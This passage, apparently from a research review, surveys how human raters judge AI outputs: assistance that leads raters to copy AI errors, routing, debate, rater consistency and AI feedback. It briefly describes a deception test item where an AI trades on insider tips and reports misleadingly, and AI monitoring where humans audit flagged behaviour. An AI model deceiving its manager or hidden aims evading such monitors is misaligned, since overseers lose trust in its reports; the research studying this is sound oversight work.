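Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. When the committee saw Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items it got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Perfect selection between the committee's and Sonnet's answers would therefore have scored about 72.4% instead of 78.0%. It may be sensible for a rater to follow an AI that is usually right, but a verdict that repeats the AI's answer adds no new information.

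One item involved an AI that bought shares after several insider tips and then reported the trade to its manager. The AI mentioned the tips in its report, so the correct answer was "not deceptive", though this is debatable because it also denied acting directly on them. All three unassisted raters chose this answer. Sonnet offered both answers but favoured "deceptive", and all three assisted raters chose that one, with less confidence than the unassisted raters had reported.

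Offering alternatives did little to prevent such errors. In the deception dataset that included this item, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Splitting tasks between people and AI often left people with little to do. In a dataset on cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

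The comparisons between forms of help are observational. The researchers ran them as separate studies with different people, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. On the robot tasks, for instance, 11 people worked without help, 21 with suggestions and 43 with task splitting. With groups this small, a few unusually careful people could have affected the results. But the assisted groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, which fits copying much better than a difference in ability. Less able groups should have done worse on every kind of item. The experiment can't show which kind of help is better, because each used a different AI.

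Some of the harm also came from how the researchers set up the help. Neither assistant could search the web, and Sonnet's suggestions lowered committee accuracy by 26 points on questions that called for a search. On a small dataset about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

### Choosing whose answer to use

Since nobody knows in advance whether the human or the AI answer is right, a developer needs a rule for choosing between them. Using such a rule is called routing. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, AI, form of help and confidence measure. On average, routing scored 0.3 percentage points below using only the human answers or only the AI answers, whichever was better, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

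The average includes some modest successes. One rule was to compare how much the three human raters agreed with each other and how much five answers from Sonnet did, then follow the more consistent source. Across all test items, it was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

Routing rules work poorly because confidence is a weak sign of who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The hardest errors to catch are those the AI makes consistently. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five while the committee was right. The rule chose the AI's answer in ties, so it kept the wrong answer even when the three people agreed. Xu and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-5-mini, where routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%,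 a difference far too small for their experiment to confirm.

### Help that worked

Routing, which uses human verdicts where the AI is unsure, did better in the Gemini fact-checking experiment. The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that matched. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. The majority verdict of unassisted raters was right on 71.3% of those 280, so using it for them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

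The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on sentences where the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, these raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence didn't seem to mislead them. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

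Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers gave raters evidence and used majority voting and routing. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement. In a later round with more practised raters, evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

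Xu and colleagues also found that AI suggestions can help raters. When raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Raters gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, has had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, which could be arguing for a false claim. So debate was better than one-sided advice, but not necessarily better than no help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit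 for people. But in the fact-checking experiment, showing raters two opposing arguments didn't improve their accuracy. The AI had no training in debate, and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other form of help, so they may have ignored it.

These studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Help raised accuracy mainly when it gave raters evidence they could check, or when the AI's suggestions were right. The fact-checking experiment also used help only on items where the AI was unsure and people were already more accurate than it was. The October 2026 study offered help on every item, including those where the AI was confidently wrong, and its assistants gave answers without sources. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that it is hard to help judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually right. Developers can ask people for a verdict before showing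 them any advice, which preserves their own corrections even if they then change their minds.

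## How much research there is and where it is missing

Human limits get substantial attention in economics, at least, although writers on AI safety often describe the subject as neglected. Enke sorted the behavioural economics papers published in five leading journals between 2000 and 2023 into six topics. The share on bounded rationality doubled from about 20% to about 40%. The growth began in the mid-2010s and mostly displaced research on strategic thinking and social motives.

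This is a share of behavioural papers only, and someone else might have sorted the papers differently. Enke thinks the count understates the recent growth, because many of the older papers on bounded rationality didn't examine attention, memory or other mental processes, and many new papers were still awaiting publication. *Behavioral Attenuation*, for example, came too late for the count but will appear in the *Journal of Political Economy*, one of the five journals. Enke's publication list has five other working papers on bounded rationality from 2026, including one with Graeber on AI agents. Economists have been slower to apply these ideas in fields such as finance and labour, where Enke says the work is only beginning.

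### Calls for psychologists in AI safety

In the 2010s, guides for newcomers to AI safety usually recommended studying mathematics and computer science, and a few people in the field objected that this left out psychology. One of them was Linda Linsefors, who had a background in physics and mathematics. Linsefors asked on the forum LessWrong what human preferences are made of, without knowing whether another research community had already answered the question. Psychologists had been studying for decades how people form preferences, so part of the problem was that researchers in the two fields had little contact.

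*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) turned the complaint into a research programme. It gave four reasons people may answer questions about their values badly: they have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, their cognitive capacity is limited, and the right answer sometimes depends on the customs of a particular community. Irving and Askell were especially interested in debates between two AI systems before a human judge. AI systems couldn't yet hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played all three parts.

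In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, with one arguing for the false answer. The lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest expert. The honest expert didn't realise this, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

Irving and Askell's paper ended with seven questions for social scientists. They asked how well untrained people judge debates, how to identify good judges, and whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others. They also asked whether training or teamwork improves judging, which questions people answer best, and which rules make a debate easier to judge.

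Four years later, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still listed mistakes due to limited time, attention or care among the method's problems, though it classed them as tractable. Many of the questions in AISI's research agenda come from Irving and Askell. Researchers have since tested several of these, including pooling, discussion and AI assistance, so a question on the agenda may already have been studied.

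The agenda is more informative where it identifies specific missing experiments. For instance, dishonest debaters in human trials of debate could win by using ambiguous language. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination in 2020 to prevent this, but AISI notes that more recent human experiments haven't used it. AISI also knows of no human experiments on whether a small change in the material people see can drastically change the result of a debate or similar procedure.

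### Five bottlenecks and four questions

Voudouris and colleagues, whose 2026 paper calls human judgements "strikingly under-examined", make the broadest case for more research. Irving is one of the co-authors. They point out that developers rely on human judgement well beyond preference training, including when they select training data, audit finished systems and oversee AI agents at work. They name five bottlenecks in this supervision, which the examples here illustrate:

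| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | People choose one bet but put a higher price on the other |
| Plural and contested values | Two raters understand both answers and want different things from them |
| Limited attention and throughput | A physician stops reading before the advice on bone scans |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A supervisor can't work out what would have happened if an AI agent had acted differently |
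| Expertise-limited verification | A lay rater can't check whether a dose is safe |

Several of the same researchers organised a half-day workshop for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. In their proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, set out four questions:

- What should developers align AI with, given that people's values differ, depend on context and change over time?
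- How can people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are?
- How does using AI change people's values, and how should developers respond?
- What do people's ratings of AI outputs actually measure?

The third question raises a problem that better measurement alone can't solve. If people come to prefer short answers because their AI system gives short answers, their ratings from before and after their preference changed may both be accurate, and the developer would still have to decide which ratings to use.

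On the fourth question, the organisers say that psychologists have studied biases in judgement for decades, but that researchers have "rarely" applied this work to the evaluation of open-ended text. This claim is narrower than "under-examined" and easier to defend, because it describes a failure to use existing research rather than a lack of research.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 papers on AI alignment, concludes that the question of what human values are is still under-examined. Philosophers have written a great deal about this question, so the alignment literature may lack connections to philosophy more than it lacks ideas.

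### Text, morals and experts

Research on how people judge text has grown quickly since 2025. Mouse-tracking and eye-tracking studies show what raters read and what they skip. There is less evidence on how the difficulty of a text affects raters' verdicts. In the attenuation experiments, researchers usually changed one number and measured how strongly people responded. To run a comparable experiment on text, researchers could plant one, two or four equally serious errors in an answer, ask raters how sure they are, and check whether unsure raters respond less to the extra errors.

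Ghafouri and colleagues provide some evidence on moral judgements of text. They analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. In three pairs of requests, both requests had the same meaning but different wording. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request with the same meaning.

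The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the requests. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But a rater who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, so removing inconsistent raters could make the data stricter without making it more accurate. They leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

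Much less is known about how moral judgements of AI change over months or years. The longer of the kidney studies lasted about two weeks. Political scientists have followed people for longer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a well-known 1964 result by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related over time, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. Developers who reuse old ratings to train new systems need to know whether those ratings are similarly unstable.

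Researchers have studied experts more than the general complaint of neglect suggests, at least in medicine, but they often publish little about how reliable those experts are. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked at 14 studies with expert ratings of answers to medical questions. Only four reported how well the experts agreed, and only one released the ratings.

Bologna and colleagues then had six physicians rate 300 answers, some by other physicians and some by AI. The physicians rated each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, for up to six of its sentences. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

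| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | About 0.9 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | About 0.3 |
| Average time per answer | 4.0 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

A physician can often check a fact by reading one sentence, but whether that sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer. The best way to collect ratings therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. Sentence-by-sentence rating doesn't have to take twice as long, because rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six.

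### Repeats, time and workload

There is much less data on whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates an output twice. Researchers have run some repeat tests, but very small ones. In Bologna's study, each physician repeated only six answers in each format, too few to show which format was more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave exactly the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 repeats. Even if those repeats were independent, the true rate could be from about 47% to 82%.

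Developers sometimes base important decisions on small samples. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started with 821 usable judgements but dropped the ties and every judgement of "slightly better", which left 291 pairs for training and testing its model. It excluded the slight preferences because people had repeated these choices less reliably, a finding based on only 29 comparisons. The exclusion may have been right, but it also removed the informative close calls.

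Better data on how often raters repeat their choices would be fairly cheap. If the rate is about 68%, estimating it to within three percentage points takes about 930 repeated judgements. Bologna's physicians took four minutes to rate a whole answer and earned $25 an hour. At that speed and pay, 930 repeats would take 62 hours and cost about $1,550. The repeats would have to come from many raters, because one person's repeats wouldn't be independent evidence about everyone else.

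Evidence on workload is just as limited. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding, rushed and frustrating a task felt. *onPanda* (2026), which presents a tool for correcting AI outputs piece by piece, used an adapted version with three annotators. On a scale from 0 to 10, workload averaged 3.1 for onPanda and 5.4 and 6.8 for two other tools. One annotator found it "mentally taxing" to keep long texts in mind while ranking them. That fits what psychologists know about working memory, but a test with three people, run by the tool's own developers, can't show how demanding rating tasks usually are.

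Bologna's six physicians found rating whole answers less demanding, but felt they did the job better when they rated sentences. A developer who chose the format with the lowest workload might therefore get worse judgements of correctness.

Time is easier to record than workload, because rating software can log it automatically. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) mentioned completion times and annotator identities as details that can accompany a dataset. Publishing both would let other researchers compare each rater's quick and slow judgments, which they can't do if a dataset contains only the winning answers.

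### AI feedback and written principles

These gaps may matter less if developers need fewer human ratings. In training with AI feedback, people write principles, an AI uses them to compare answers, and a reward model learns from the AI's comparisons. A developer who can pay for 1,000 hours of human judgement could get 30,000 comparisons of answers at two minutes each, or ten hours of work on each of 100 principles. Ten hours would give people time to read, discuss and revise each principle. Errors from fatigue, such as skipping the last paragraph of an answer, would then be much less of a problem.

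Written explanations can also shape an AI's behaviour more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

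Some researchers would go further and stop treating human behaviour as the target for AI training. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI trained to match what people do will inherit their biases, and favours starting from explicit norms. On this view, measuring raters more precisely would only help developers reproduce human behaviour, biases included, more accurately.

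But people still have to choose the norms. They also had to decide what Anthropic's constitution should contain and what counted as misbehaviour in the test. Ten hours of thought should reduce careless errors, but people may still fail to foresee how a principle will apply in thousands of situations. One badly chosen principle can also do wider damage, because it can distort every comparison the AI makes with it, while random errors in 30,000 comparisons largely cancel out.

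Principles may even be harder to judge than answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. Someone may sincerely support a principle such as "respect the user's choices" and then dislike what an AI does when following it. Ghafouri and colleagues expect human ratings to remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, though they accept that these ratings could become less important over time.

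AI judges also make errors. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the language model Qwen 3 judged the same chatbot answers three times and gave the same verdict each time in only 61.3% of cases. Newer models may be more consistent. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), an AI that assessed 50 research articles twice was more consistent than people who did the same. The paper warns that a consistent AI can repeat the same bias every time, so developers still need an independent way to check its verdicts.

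Much of that checking falls to people, and some of it is difficult. Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when developers split a question about an AI's safety into smaller ones, such as how much an experiment on a different model reveals about whether a new AI is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole safety assessment. Comparisons of chatbot answers provide little evidence about how well people make such judgements.

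Auditing strains attention in a different way. AISI expects that when automated monitors flag an AI's behaviour, a person will have to confirm any response with serious downsides. Nearly everything the auditor sees may be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare case that isn't. AISI wants researchers to measure this problem and look for ways to reduce it. They could, for example, plant flaws in one of every ten code files, then in one of every thousand, and compare the share of flaws that auditors catch.
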